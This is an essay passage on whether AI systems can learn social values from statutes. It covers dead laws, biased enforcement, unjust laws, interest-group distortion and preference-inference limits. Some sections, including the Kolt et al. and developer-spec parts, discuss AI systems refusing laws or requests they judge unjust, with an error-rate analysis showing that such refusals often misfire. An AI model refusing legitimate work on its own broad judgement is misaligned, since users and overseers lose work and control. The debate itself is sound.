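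The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the Comstock Act to the Mailing of Prescription Drugs* (2022) that mailing drugs that can be used for abortions is legal unless the sender intends the recipient to use them unlawfully. It relied on a long line of decisions in which courts read the Act narrowly, and argued that Congress had accepted this reading. Louisiana, which bans nearly all abortions, disagrees. It sued, based partly on the Comstock Act, to overturn a 2023 federal rule change that let patients get mifepristone without seeing a doctor in person, according to KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged*.

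In May 2026 the Supreme Court kept mifepristone available by post while the case continues. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the Comstock Act makes these mailings a crime and calling the manufacturers' business a "criminal enterprise" (JURIST, *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal*, 2026). Dorf (*The Mifepristone Dissents by Justices Thomas and Alito Are a Hot Mess*, 2026) finds it encouraging that no other justice joined this argument, but thinks others might in a later case. A federal appeals court heard the case again that September. Henderson (*FDA Lawyer Leaves Door Wide Open for Mifepristone Restrictions*, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer avoided saying whether the drug should remain available through online appointments.

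If a court or a future administration revived the Comstock Act, the prosecutions would result from a vote in 1873 and the views of a few officials today. They would not show that the public had come to oppose abortion pills. An unenforced law can therefore have large effects on people's lives even if it provides almost no evidence of what people value now.

### Desuetude

Some legal systems prevent this kind of revival with the doctrine of desuetude, under which a law can lose its force through long and open disuse. The idea comes from Roman law. According to a passage in the Digest, the sixth-century collection of Roman legal writings, statutes bind people only because the people have accepted them, so the people can end a law either by voting or, through their conduct, "by the silent agreement of everyone".

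West Virginia is unusual among American states in accepting the doctrine. Its leading case, Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), began when the manager of an oil company embezzled nearly $400,000. The owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz, offered not to have the manager prosecuted if he repaid the money. A state law of 1923 made such offers a crime, and the state bar's ethics committee wanted a public reprimand. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because it found that this part of the law had lapsed. It held that a criminal statute may become void if it meets three conditions:

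- The statute forbids only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them, and not acts that are wrong in themselves.
- People have broken it openly and widely for a long time.
- The authorities have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The last reported prosecution under the 1923 law was in 1938, and the court found no successful prosecution in the country in the previous 20 years for accepting repayment in place of criminal charges. It reasoned that singling out one person after such a long gap would be unfair because that person had no warning. The legislature can revive a lapsed law by passing it again.

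The conditions also help show when disuse is evidence of values. If a law goes unused because nobody breaks it, the lack of prosecutions does not show that people have rejected it, and the requirement of open and widespread violation excludes such laws. But the first condition is of little help to someone trying to learn values from law, because applying it already requires a view of what is wrong in itself, and that view does not come from the enforcement record. The court's example was a ban on axe murder, which would remain in force however long it went unused.

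New York's adultery ban would probably have failed the test, even though prosecutors hardly ever used it. Affairs are common but seldom open, and many people think adultery is wrong in itself.

Most American courts reject desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through disuse. *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited* (Chivers, 1992) calls this the "American Rule" and explains that courts normally set a statute aside only if it violates the constitution, and they have not treated disuse as a constitutional problem. There is also a democratic objection that desuetude would let prosecutors in effect repeal any statute they disliked by ignoring it for long enough, a power the legislature never gave them. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel, however, argued that desuetude serves constitutional values because it protects people from prosecution without fair warning and from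 arbitrary enforcement.

Bickel seems right about fairness to defendants. But for inferring what people value, whether courts accept the doctrine matters less than whether anyone can tell which laws have fallen out of use. Under the American rule, an unenforced law has the same formal status as an enforced one, so readers can't tell them apart from the text.

### Reading enforcement in place of the text

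An obvious remedy is to ignore the written law and look at what officials do. Justice Felix Frankfurter took this approach in 1961, when the Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's 1879 ban on using contraceptives. The state had apparently brought only one prosecution, a test case, and drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Quoting an earlier opinion, Frankfurter wrote that established practice is often "tougher and truer law than the dead words of the written text".

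Less than five months after the decision, the police arrested two people who had opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. Their appeal led the Court to strike down the ban in 1965. The law had not stopped the drugstores, but it had kept birth control clinics closed for about two decades, which mattered most to women who couldn't afford a private doctor. No clinics were prosecuted in those years because none were open. Likewise, Wisconsin's 1849 law stopped abortions in 2022 without any new convictions.

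The number of charges under a law depends on how often people break it, how many of the offences the police learn about, and how many of those lead to charges, so three very different laws in one city could each produce ten charges a year.

| Offence | Offences a year | Share that police learn of | Share of those that lead to charges | Charges a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arson | 25 | 80% | 50% | 10 |
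| Adultery | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Assault on homeless people | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 10 |

Arson charges are rare because arson is rare. Comparing charges with offences would show this, since 40% of arsons lead to a charge. But only 1% of assaults on homeless people do, which is much closer to the rate for adultery (0.1%) than to the rate for arson. An AI system that learned values from these rates might conclude that the city more or less tolerates such assaults, when the rate could be low because the police don't take the victims seriously.

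Real enforcement records have the same problem. In 2018 the *Washington Post* examined more than 50,000 killings in large American cities and found that police had made an arrest in 63% of those with white victims and 47% of those with Black victims. Some of the gap may be because some killings are harder to solve, for example when witnesses won't talk. At most, the figures suggest that public institutions put less effort into protecting some people than others, not that Americans partly approve of murder when the victim is Black.

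Bias also affects which offenders the police catch. The American Civil Liberties Union calculated that in 2018 Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. Marijuana arrests mostly reflect where the police patrol and whom they search, rather than local attitudes to the drug.

The records can also be incomplete. New York's figure of 10 people since 1979 leaves out anyone who also faced a more serious charge. The sponsor of the repeal gave a total of 13 people charged, which may be too low. These differences hardly matter for adultery, but they could be large for common offences, because prosecutors often drop or reduce charges in return for a guilty plea. Charging data also leave out uses of a law outside the criminal courts. Before the Supreme Court struck down bans on gay sex in 2003,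 some judges cited these rarely enforced laws when they denied gay parents custody of their children.

An unenforced law is easier to interpret if we know whether the people harmed by the offence have asked for enforcement. Few betrayed spouses in New York seem to have wanted the state to jail their partners, which supports the view that the public saw no need for the adultery law. In Detroit, by contrast, thousands of rape victims went through a long and invasive medical examination so that the police could look for their attackers. In 2009, a prosecutor discovered about 11,000 rape kits, the sealed evidence from these examinations, in a police storage building. Most had never been tested. The victims' decision to be examined is much better evidence of how people regard rape than the failure of the police to test the kits.

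## What do unjust laws show about values?

Rape victims in Detroit had a good law that the police neglected to apply. Other laws are unjust as written, and they can mislead an observer in two ways. When lawmakers shut some people out of politics, the law can misrepresent what the population wants, and a good survey would correct the error. The law accurately reflects a bad value when most people want something cruel and get it, and in that case a good survey would only confirm that they want it.

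### Laws made without the people they governed

In 1900 about 58% of Mississippi's people were Black. The state's 1890 constitution required voters to pay a poll tax and to read a passage of the constitution or explain it to an official's satisfaction. By 1892 fewer than 9,000 of about 147,000 Black men of voting age had registered, and they made up roughly 11% of registered voters. In 1904 legislators who answered to this electorate passed a law separating streetcar passengers by race, one of the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South until the 1960s.

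Suppose 90% of white adults and 5% of Black adults in Mississippi supported separate seating. Support would be about 81% among registered voters but only 41% among all adults. The statute would be good evidence of what registered voters wanted but a very misleading guide to public opinion in the state as a whole.

These levels of support are invented, but Black Southerners left real evidence of their views. Between 1900 and 1906 they boycotted segregated streetcars in more than 25 cities, although many had no other easy way to get to work.

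Excluding Black voters also distorted laws that did not mention race. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in much of the South, and the share of Mississippi's Black adults who were registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2014) found that after the tests ended, turnout and state funding rose more in counties with larger Black populations. So these states' earlier budgets, like their segregation statutes, misrepresented what residents wanted.

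Better measurement can correct this kind of error, because a survey can include people who cannot vote. But they must be able to answer safely. A Black sharecropper in 1904, for example, had good reason to lie to a stranger who asked about segregation.

### Laws that matched what most people wanted

In February 1942, two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from parts of the United States. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast into camps, and about two-thirds of them were American citizens. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders. In a national survey that March, 93% of Americans approved of moving Japanese immigrants without citizenship away from the coast. A smaller majority, 59%, wanted to move Japanese American citizens too, and 25% were against it.

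Exclusion played some part here, since federal law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens. But the people whom the army removed made up less than 0.1% of the population, so counting all of them as opponents would have lowered the 59% support by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Some Jim Crow laws were also examples of this failure. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. Black Americans were about a tenth of the population, so even if Gallup had missed all of them and every one approved, the total would have been only about 14%. Letting everyone vote would probably not have ended the bans on interracial marriage in most states that had them. In 2000, two in five Alabama voters still voted to keep their state's ban, which was already void.

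A more accurate poll in 1942 would have made an observer more confident that the public wanted Japanese Americans removed, but it would not have indicated that removing them was wrong. An AI system built to carry out the majority's wishes would have helped compile the lists of people to remove.

Better information might have done more than better measurement. Some people supported the removal of Japanese Americans because they believed rumours of sabotage, but a commission that Congress later appointed found no documented case of sabotage or espionage by them on the West Coast. False beliefs are only part of the explanation, because the United States was also at war with Germany and Italy and did not remove whole communities of German and Italian Americans. The commission blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". In 1988 Congress apologised and gave each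 survivor $20,000.

Later opinion had condemned the removal by 1988, but nobody could have learned that from a poll in 1942. Current surveys likewise can't show which of today's laws people will come to regret.

### Ely's attention to groups shut out of politics

The legal scholar John Hart Ely proposed a way to spot suspect laws without first deciding which values are right. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he argued that judges should generally leave moral choices to legislatures and intervene when the political process has broken down. This can happen when the people in power block the routes by which others could replace them, as Mississippi did with its literacy test. It can also happen when everyone can vote but a hostile majority refuses to give a minority's interests the weight it gives anyone else's. If no other group will trade support with that minority, it keeps losing, whereas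 most groups that lose one vote can make such trades and win the next.

Under Ely's theory, an observer would check who could vote when a law passed and whether lawmakers placed the burden on people unlike themselves. A burden that white legislators place on Black people deserves more suspicion than one they place on white people, because legislators seldom undervalue their own group. Ely thought courts should be more willing to strike down laws that disadvantaged women if the laws were passed when women could not participate fully in politics. The current legislature could then decide whether to pass them again. An observer could similarly give little weight to a 1910 statute on wives' property until legislators whom women helped elect had voted on it.

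The test would flag both the streetcar law and the wartime removal, but it depends on moral judgement more than Ely hoped. Burglars also lose every vote on burglary and face hostile legislators. Ely answered that a burglary law has an obvious purpose apart from hostility. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1980 that we can't separate prejudice from justified disapproval without judging the conduct itself. In 1958, for example, most Americans would have called their disapproval of interracial marriage justified.

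Olson's theory of why groups organise suggests that a test for hated minorities might also overlook people who struggle to organise, such as the rural poor, who can vote and face no special hatred but have no lobby. Ackerman (1985) pointed out in *Beyond Carolene Products* that a visible, close-knit minority can often organise more easily than people who are scattered or anonymous.

### King's criteria

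Martin Luther King Jr. wrote his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in April 1963, after police in Alabama arrested him for leading a banned march. Local clergymen had criticised the protests, and King explained why he urged people to obey some laws and break others. He gave several marks of an unjust law, most of which an observer can look up.

| King's mark of an unjust law | What an observer could check |
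|---|---|
| It degrades the people it applies to | No record settles this; it takes a moral judgement |
| A majority imposes it on a minority but does not follow it | Who must obey and who is exempt |
| The minority had no vote for the legislature that passed it | Registration and turnout records |
| It is fair as written, but officials apply it unfairly | Permits, arrests and prosecutions, by group |

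King pointed to Alabama counties where Black people were the majority but no Black person was registered to vote. He had no objection to requiring permits for parades, but he objected to using the requirement to maintain segregation, a problem that someone reading only the text of the rule would not see.

Lawmakers can get around the test of whether a majority follows its own rule. In 1967, Virginia argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on interracial marriage treated the races equally because it punished the white spouse as well as the Black one. That ban would still be unjust by King's first mark, degradation. So would a cruel law that a majority applied to everyone, including itself, such as flogging for petty theft. But degradation is the one mark that researchers can't establish from legal records and polls.

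King insisted that people who break an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty. People who do so give unusually good evidence of what they value. Thousands of students went to jail for sitting at segregated lunch counters, which showed that they held views Southern statutes did not reflect.

### Radbruch's formula and Hart's reply

Gustav Radbruch was a legal philosopher and former German justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his university post. In 1946 he proposed a rule, now called Radbruch's formula, for judges dealing with Nazi statutes. Under it, judges should normally apply an enacted law even if it is unjust, because people need law to be predictable. But the law must give way if its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. And if its makers deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch considered the core of justice, it was never law. Germany's Constitutional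 Court followed this reasoning in 1968, when it held that a 1941 decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship had been void from the start.

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), arguing that a wicked law is still law and that people should say plainly that it is too wicked to obey. He discussed a German woman who reported her husband in 1944 for insulting Hitler because she wanted to be rid of him. A court sentenced him to death, though the authorities sent him to the front instead. After the war, a court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. Hart thought it more honest to admit that the Nazi statute had been law, and then either let her go or openly punish her under a new, retroactive law. He had relied on an inaccurate report of the postwar court's reasoning, but the dilemma was real.

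Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that such definitions can be dangerous, because what people "mistakenly accept as real" tends to become real when they accept it. Citizens who get used to calling a dictator's decrees law may start to feel bound by them. Fuller also stressed that the Nazis used secret and retroactive laws. Secret laws are particularly poor evidence of what the public values, because voters can't react to a law they have never seen.

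Hart's approach is better for learning what people valued, and Radbruch's is better for deciding what to do. If a developer removed every grossly unjust statute from a system's training data, the system would learn much too favourable a picture of the societies that passed them. It would be better to keep the statutes in the record, marked as evidence of what their makers wanted, and to refuse to act on them. Radbruch deliberately set a high threshold, though. The citizenship decree meets it, and perhaps the removal of Japanese Americans does too, but an unfair tax would not, so people would still have to pay it.

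### What writers on AI propose

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether an unjust law is law at all. They say an AI system should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they find it harder to say what it should do about extractive taxes. One example is a tax that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged in court. Another is a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through democratic politics, for which they cite Ely.

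The two taxes call for different remedies. A survey would probably find that most people oppose the first, but it might find solid support for the second, since most people would gain from a tax that somebody else pays. Boeglin's reply that we should reform flawed law for everyone also helps least with the second tax, because the people with a reason to seek reform lack the power to get it.

Kolt and colleagues worry that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law less certain and less equally applied, and eventually erode the rule of law. Prosecutors and judges already have some discretion of this kind, but they are individually accountable in ways that AI systems are not.

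A system that refuses to follow laws it judges unjust can end up refusing mostly acceptable ones, even if its judgement is usually right. Suppose it must act under 10,000 laws, 50 of them gravely unjust, and it recognises 95% of the unjust laws but wrongly condemns 2% of the others. It will refuse to follow about 48 unjust laws and 199 acceptable ones, so four out of five refusals will be mistakes. A stricter test that condemned only extreme injustice might catch 30 of the 50 and misjudge one acceptable law in a thousand, or about 10. Three-quarters of its refusals would then be right, but the system would still follow 20 unjust laws. The case for a high threshold like Radbruch's is therefore good in a working democracy, where gravely unjust laws are a small share of the statute book, but much weaker in a country where they are common.

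Perfect obedience also has dangers. Kolt and colleagues consider people's ability to resist law one of its strengths. The lunch-counter protests worked because students could walk in and sit down. An automated door that admitted only the customers the law allowed would have prevented the protests, which were evidence of what the students valued.

### International human rights as a fallback

Kolt and colleagues suggest one possible response, which is to align AI systems with the human rights in international law, even where a country's own law violates them. Anthropic based some of its early training principles on the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

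The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a good standard for the cases where polls fail. Article 16 gives adults the right to marry "without any limitation due to race", ten years before Gallup found 4% approval of interracial marriage in the United States. Article 21 calls for equal suffrage, which Mississippi denied. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding 1966 treaty, lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency, but not in ways that discriminate solely by race. The wartime removal of Japanese Americans would have violated that condition.

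Consent to these documents is incomplete. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, among them the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which was then building apartheid. Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote, so the Declaration too excluded many people from the decision. The Covenant binds only countries that join it. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United States ratified it in 1992 with a reservation that preserved the death penalty for crimes committed by minors.

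Human rights law is also incomplete. It sets no fair rate of tax, so it would not settle either of the tax examples. The Declaration's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination does not mention sexual orientation, and a UN committee of experts had to interpret the Covenant as including it in 1994. That interpretation may have been right, but the governments that joined the Covenant elect the committee's members, and ordinary voters have no direct say.

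Human rights law is also weak evidence of what people value. Governments sometimes sign treaties to please allies or donors, and the Soviet Union ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973 while imprisoning dissidents. Human rights are more useful as a limit on what an AI system will help a government do than as a record of what its citizens want.

### What developers tell their models

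Leading AI developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and some passages deal with defective laws. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires its models to operate within applicable law, but only in ways consistent with its "red-line principles". These rule out helping with genocide, torture, forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance. They also forbid using the models to exclude people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life. A model can add context, provide safety-critical information or refuse a request when needed to uphold these principles.

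This is close to Radbruch's approach, with obedience as the normal rule and a short list of extreme exceptions. An earlier version had a blunter rule, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*: the assistant should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". Thezvi questions whether US law requires this. In 1960, such a rule would have stopped an assistant from helping students plan a sit-in. OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe changes that mainly concern teenagers and how models handle false premises, and do not mention the rule on law.

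If a country's law forces a model to leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, OpenAI also requires the answer to include what type of information is missing and why. A user who asks about a banned political party would then at least know that the law had shaped the answer.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, relies more on judgement. It lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, alongside equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Anthropic warns that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change to make such concentrations more likely. Claude's support for checks and balances therefore "need not be contingent on these being required by law". The company wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even if Anthropic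 makes the request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Anthropic suggests judging whether power is legitimate by asking whether people gained it by methods widely recognised as fair, whether it is subject to real checks, and whether they act openly. Mississippi's 1890 constitution shows why these questions can be difficult to answer. Delegates adopted it at a public convention, and the US Supreme Court let its voting rules stand in 1898. Most white Mississippians would have called the process fair. But the constitution fails the test of accountability, because the people it excluded could not vote anyone out, and Anthropic separately names voter suppression as an illegitimate way to hold power. Claude should therefore refuse to help a county design a biased literacy test even if a statute authorised it.

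A model can still misjudge a law under either company's approach. OpenAI limits that risk with a short list of exceptions, which could miss injustices nobody thought to include. Anthropic gives Claude more discretion but wants it to prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over more drastic action. One reason it gives is that a model can repeat an error across many conversations, whereas a mistaken official usually affects one office.

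## Can the distortions be found and corrected?

Nay recommends law as a record of social values if someone parses it properly, which includes deciding how much weight each law deserves. The weights could vary by field, because some areas of law match what people think better than others. Legal scholars have also designed ways for judges to give less weight to statutes that interest groups obtained or that are out of date. An AI system could use both methods.

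### Where criminal law matches what people think

Researchers have compared criminal law closely with ordinary people's judgements. *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (Robinson and Darley, 1995) reports eighteen studies in which people without legal training read short accounts of possible crimes and decided how much punishment, if any, the person in each account deserved. Robinson and Darley compared these decisions with American criminal codes, including the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have drawn on.

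The codes and the public mostly agreed on general principles. People punished deliberate harm more than careless harm, excused some offenders with severe mental illness, and accepted that a good reason can justify an act that would normally be a crime. They often disagreed with the codes about particular rules.

| Situation | Common rule in the codes | What people in the studies thought |
|---|---|---|
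| Someone takes a substantial step towards a crime but gets no further | Guilty of an attempt | 77% would impose no punishment |
| A bystander could safely rescue a stranger but does nothing | No crime | About 80% would hold the bystander liable |
| A robber kills someone by accident during the robbery | Murder, in many states | Usually less serious than manslaughter |
| Someone helps another person commit a crime | Same liability as the main offender | Less blame, depending on how much the helper did |

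The codes tend to set a threshold and treat everyone past it alike, whereas people in the studies saw degrees of blame. Someone who learned values from the codes would therefore have a good idea of which facts matter to people but would often misjudge how much each one matters.

Some of the disagreement with the codes may be about how well the justice system works rather than about values. People were willing to excuse much more force against thieves and attackers than the codes allow. Robinson and Darley suggest that these people may have doubted that the police would catch the offender or that the courts would punish him.

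Robinson and Kurzban's later study, *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), found much stronger agreement about how crimes rank. They asked people to order 24 short scenarios by the punishment deserved. In one of the mildest, a man takes two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet, and in one of the worst, he kidnaps, rapes, tortures and kills a child.

They measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. For *m* people who rank *n* crimes, W = 12*S*/(*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)), where the ranks that each crime received are added up and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three people all rank three crimes in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, *S* is 18 and W is 1. If one of them swaps the two most serious crimes, the totals become 3, 7 and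 8, *S* falls to 14 and W falls to 0.78.

Robinson and Wilt (2021), in *Undemocratic Crimes*, report that agreement (W) was 0.95 among people who ranked the scenarios in person and 0.88 among those who did so online. They also report that the kinds of offence in the scenarios account for 94.9% of offences committed in the United States. The agreement is impressive, but many of the comparisons are easy because the scenarios range from one about pies to one about child murder.

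People agree much less about the amount of punishment. In their own studies, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, found relatively strong agreement on how traditional crimes rank in seriousness but weak agreement on sentences. Two people may both think robbery is worse than burglary, while one would give a robber two years in prison and the other ten. A statute that sets the sentence at five years may fit nearly everyone's ranking of the crimes even though few people would have chosen that number.

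### Agreement that leaves out the disputes

Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2009), in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism*, rejected the idea that people share detailed intuitions about most forms of crime. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, replied that their own claim of agreement covered only a core of theft and violence. They had deliberately built their 24 scenarios from features they expected people to agree on. In one scenario, for example, an offender steals a clock radio from a car. They expected people to disagree more about how serious the theft was if he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father. In a second study, people disagreed about drunk driving, drugs, date rape, prostitution and abortion.

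In *A Core of Agreement* (2010), Braman, Kahan and Hoffman welcomed this clarification but argued that it left the finding with little practical use. People who all condemn murder and theft still disagree about whether a battered woman who kills her husband in his sleep has committed murder, or whether friends may share digital copies of songs. A study that leaves out the disputed features of a crime cannot predict how people will judge a case that includes them.

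The critics seem right, and the same limit applies to inferring values from law. Suppose an observer is already 98% sure that most people condemn theft. A theft statute with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that only to about 99.3%. The observer has much more to learn about song-sharing and self-defence, but has less reason to trust the statutes on those subjects.

### How the grading of offences departs from public rankings

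Legislatures sort crimes into grades with different maximum sentences, so every criminal code ranks crimes by seriousness. For *The Modern Irrationalities of American Criminal Codes* (2010), Robinson, Gaeta and colleagues asked Pennsylvania residents to judge the relative seriousness of more than a hundred offences and found a "startling conflict" with the state's grades. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported significant disparities in nearly a hundred instances in *Penn Law students present research to Pa. legislature on penalties* (2010). The University of Pennsylvania Criminal Law Research Group (2011) found serious conflicts in New Jersey too.

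People can agree closely about how serious different crimes are and still disagree with the code, because legislators don't grade all the crimes at once. Robinson, Gaeta and colleagues blame this mismatch on increasingly frequent amendments, made without regard to the rest of the code. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania's *More Law, Less Justice* (2023), the state's code had 282 offences and sub-offences in 1972 and now has more than 2,300. If legislators choose each new penalty in response to the latest scandal, the code can rank two crimes in an order that no legislator voted for.

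Robinson and Wilt identify four common reasons why criminal law departs from the public's sense of justice. Legislators may misjudge what the public thinks, give in to interest groups, put deterrence ahead of fairness on the advice of experts, or pass very broad laws that leave prosecutors and judges to decide who deserves punishment. Each error needs a different correction, and only the influence of interest groups would leave any trace in lobbying records.

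Their main examples of misjudgement involve prominent issues, where McAdams's theory says legislators should do best. In an Ohio survey, 88.4% of people supported a "three strikes" law, which imposes a life sentence for a third serious crime. When the same people then read about an offender whom such a law would cover, only 16.9% chose life in prison. After a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity of trying to kill President Reagan, 74% of people in a telephone poll thought justice had not been done. Kansas legislators later cited public anger when they narrowed the insanity defence. But in a study that described offenders whose illness had destroyed their understanding or self-control, between 66% and 92% of participants would not have held them liable, depending on the facts. A three-strikes law is therefore poor evidence of what people think a particular burglar deserves,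 even though it is good evidence that they like the idea.

Robinson and Wilt's clearest examples of interest-group pressure include the special penalties for stealing milk crates in Virginia and North Carolina. Theft is part of the core on which people agree, so sorting laws by field would give these provisions a high weight. An observer therefore has to sort laws provision by provision, which takes far more work and evidence.

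The District of Columbia tried to use public opinion to improve its whole criminal code. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Appendix I Public Opinion Data* describes online surveys of residents that the commission ran in 2019 while drafting a replacement for a code that dates from 1901. The city's council passed the new code in 2022, but Congress, where District residents have no voting member, blocked it the following year and so kept the old offense grades in force.

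### Discounts that judges could apply

Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who became a federal judge, proposed in the 1980s that courts read special-interest statutes narrowly. A judge may extend a statute that serves a general purpose to cases the legislature overlooked, but should treat a bargain with an industry like a contract and give the industry only what the text grants. Suppose a state bans heavy lorries from its roads on Sundays but exempts those carrying milk because dairy companies asked it to. A cheese company that claimed the same exemption would lose. An AI system could limit its inferences in the same way, learning from the exemption that milk lorries may drive on Sundays, but not that people care more about dairy products than about quiet roads.

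Jonathan Macey, another law professor, gave different advice in 1986. He argued that interest groups often disguise their bargains as measures for the public good, and that judges should interpret such statutes by their stated purpose. If the stated purpose in the preamble to the milk exemption is to keep fresh food in the shops, a judge might refuse the exemption to a lorry taking milk powder to a port, which would make the disguise less useful to the dairy companies.

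Even a false statement of purpose can be evidence of values, because drafters choose reasons that they expect voters to approve of. The preamble is therefore some evidence that people care about fresh food, but much weaker evidence that they would accept noisy Sundays to get it, since drafters give up nothing by writing a preamble.

Einer Elhauge's *Statutory Default Rules* (2008) deals more with outdated law. When a statute is unclear, Elhauge wants courts to choose the reading that today's legislature would most likely enact, judging from its recent official acts. Calabresi would have let courts revise clear statutes as well. If a court can't tell what the legislature would prefer, Elhauge sometimes favours the reading that hurts whichever side can more easily get the legislature's attention. If the court ruled against the dairy companies, they would soon get a bill introduced to reverse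 the ruling, and legislators would have to take a position. If it ruled against residents who dislike lorries, the legislature might not act, regardless of what its members thought of the ruling.

This approach reduces the effect of lag but not of lobbying. The dairy companies may have as much influence over today's legislature as they had over the one that passed the exemption, so even a perfect estimate of what it would enact could differ greatly from what the public wants.

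William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, in *Super-Statutes* (2001), give extra weight to a few statutes that establish a new principle, win lasting public acceptance after long argument, and influence other areas of law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is one of their examples. Opponents in the Senate held it up for about 60 working days, and Congress strengthened it in 1972 and 1991.

Those later votes are better evidence of public support than survival alone. In Gilens's data, the likelihood ratios for middle-income support are about 1.5 for an adopted change and 1.2 for a failed repeal. If those ratios applied here and each event were independent, an observer who started out 50% confident that the public supported a statute would be 84% confident after four successful extensions, but only 67% confident after four failed repeals.

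### Elhauge's objection

Easterbrook's rule works only if judges can tell which statutes are special-interest bargains. In *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991), Elhauge argued that judges can't identify these bargains without a prior view of the right outcome. A judge who calls the sugar growers' influence over a tariff excessive must already have an idea of how much influence they should have. Growers whose farms depend on the tariff might deserve more say than shoppers who would save a few dollars. If the judge already knows how to balance those interests, the theory of interest groups adds nothing. Carpenter and Moss accept much of this point, since their test for capture makes researchers define the public interest first.

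The objection is more serious for a judge than for someone who only wants to know what people value. A judge who strikes down the tariff needs to justify the standard. An observer can ask a factual question that a survey could settle, such as whether most people would keep the tariff if they knew what it cost. But if the observer needs a survey for every suspicious statute, the information about values comes from the surveys, and the statutes add very little.

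### Why more law cannot settle the question

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result about this kind of problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which studies how an AI system might infer what people want from what they do. What people do depends both on their values and on how well they act on them. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and play well.

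In their notation, a reward function *R* represents the values, and a planner *p* turns them into a policy π, a complete description of behaviour, so *p*(*R*) = π. For any *R*, some planner yields the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores *R* and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any set of values.

An observer cannot find the distortions just by choosing the simplest explanation of the laws because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. For a legislature, one absurd explanation is that the public wanted every law exactly as it passed. Another is that the public wanted the opposite of every law and the legislature always defied it. A third is that the public wanted nothing and the laws had other causes. Each adds only a few words to a description of the laws. The true explanation involves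 particular values and particular lobbies, so it probably takes much longer to describe. To rule out the absurd explanations, an observer has to assume something about how lawmaking goes wrong, and that assumption cannot come from the laws themselves.

To see the difficulty, suppose a state requires shops to take back unwanted goods for a set number of days. The public wants *V* days and retailers want none. The legislature averages the two, giving the retailers a weight of *w*, so the statute sets the period at (1 − *w*) × *V* days.

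| | What the public wants | Weight of the retailers' lobby | What the statute says |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 14 days | 0% | 14 days |
| Second explanation | 28 days | 50% | 14 days |

Both explanations fit the statute perfectly, and reading more consumer law doesn't help to choose between them, because each additional statute adds another unknown preference. If another statute requires a 12-month guarantee on appliances, the public may have wanted 12 months, or it may have wanted 24 and lost half of them to the lobby.

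A single survey is not enough to correct every statute, because the lobby's influence varies from one to another. Suppose a survey finds that people want 28 days for returns, and the observer infers that the retailers had a weight of 50%. If they had the same weight in every other consumer statute, the observer could correct each one by doubling its figure. But if they had a weight of only 20% when the legislature wrote the guarantee law, the public wants 15 months. The uncorrected figure of 12 months is then wrong by three months, and the "corrected" figure of 24 is wrong by nine.

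Lobbying disclosures and donation records help show where a lobby was active, but they don't measure how much it changed the law. Kang found that lobbying on energy bills barely changed their chance of passing, even when it was very profitable. A sudden change in a lobby's influence would be more informative. If a scandal discredited the retailers' association and the legislature soon extended the return period to 28 days, the second explanation would look much more likely. The observer would still have to assume that the scandal had not changed what people wanted from shops.

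### A theft statute and a tax exemption

The checks are easier to judge with particular laws. Suppose a state has an ordinary ban on theft and a sales tax exemption for winery equipment, and the exemption has a preamble about protecting rural jobs.

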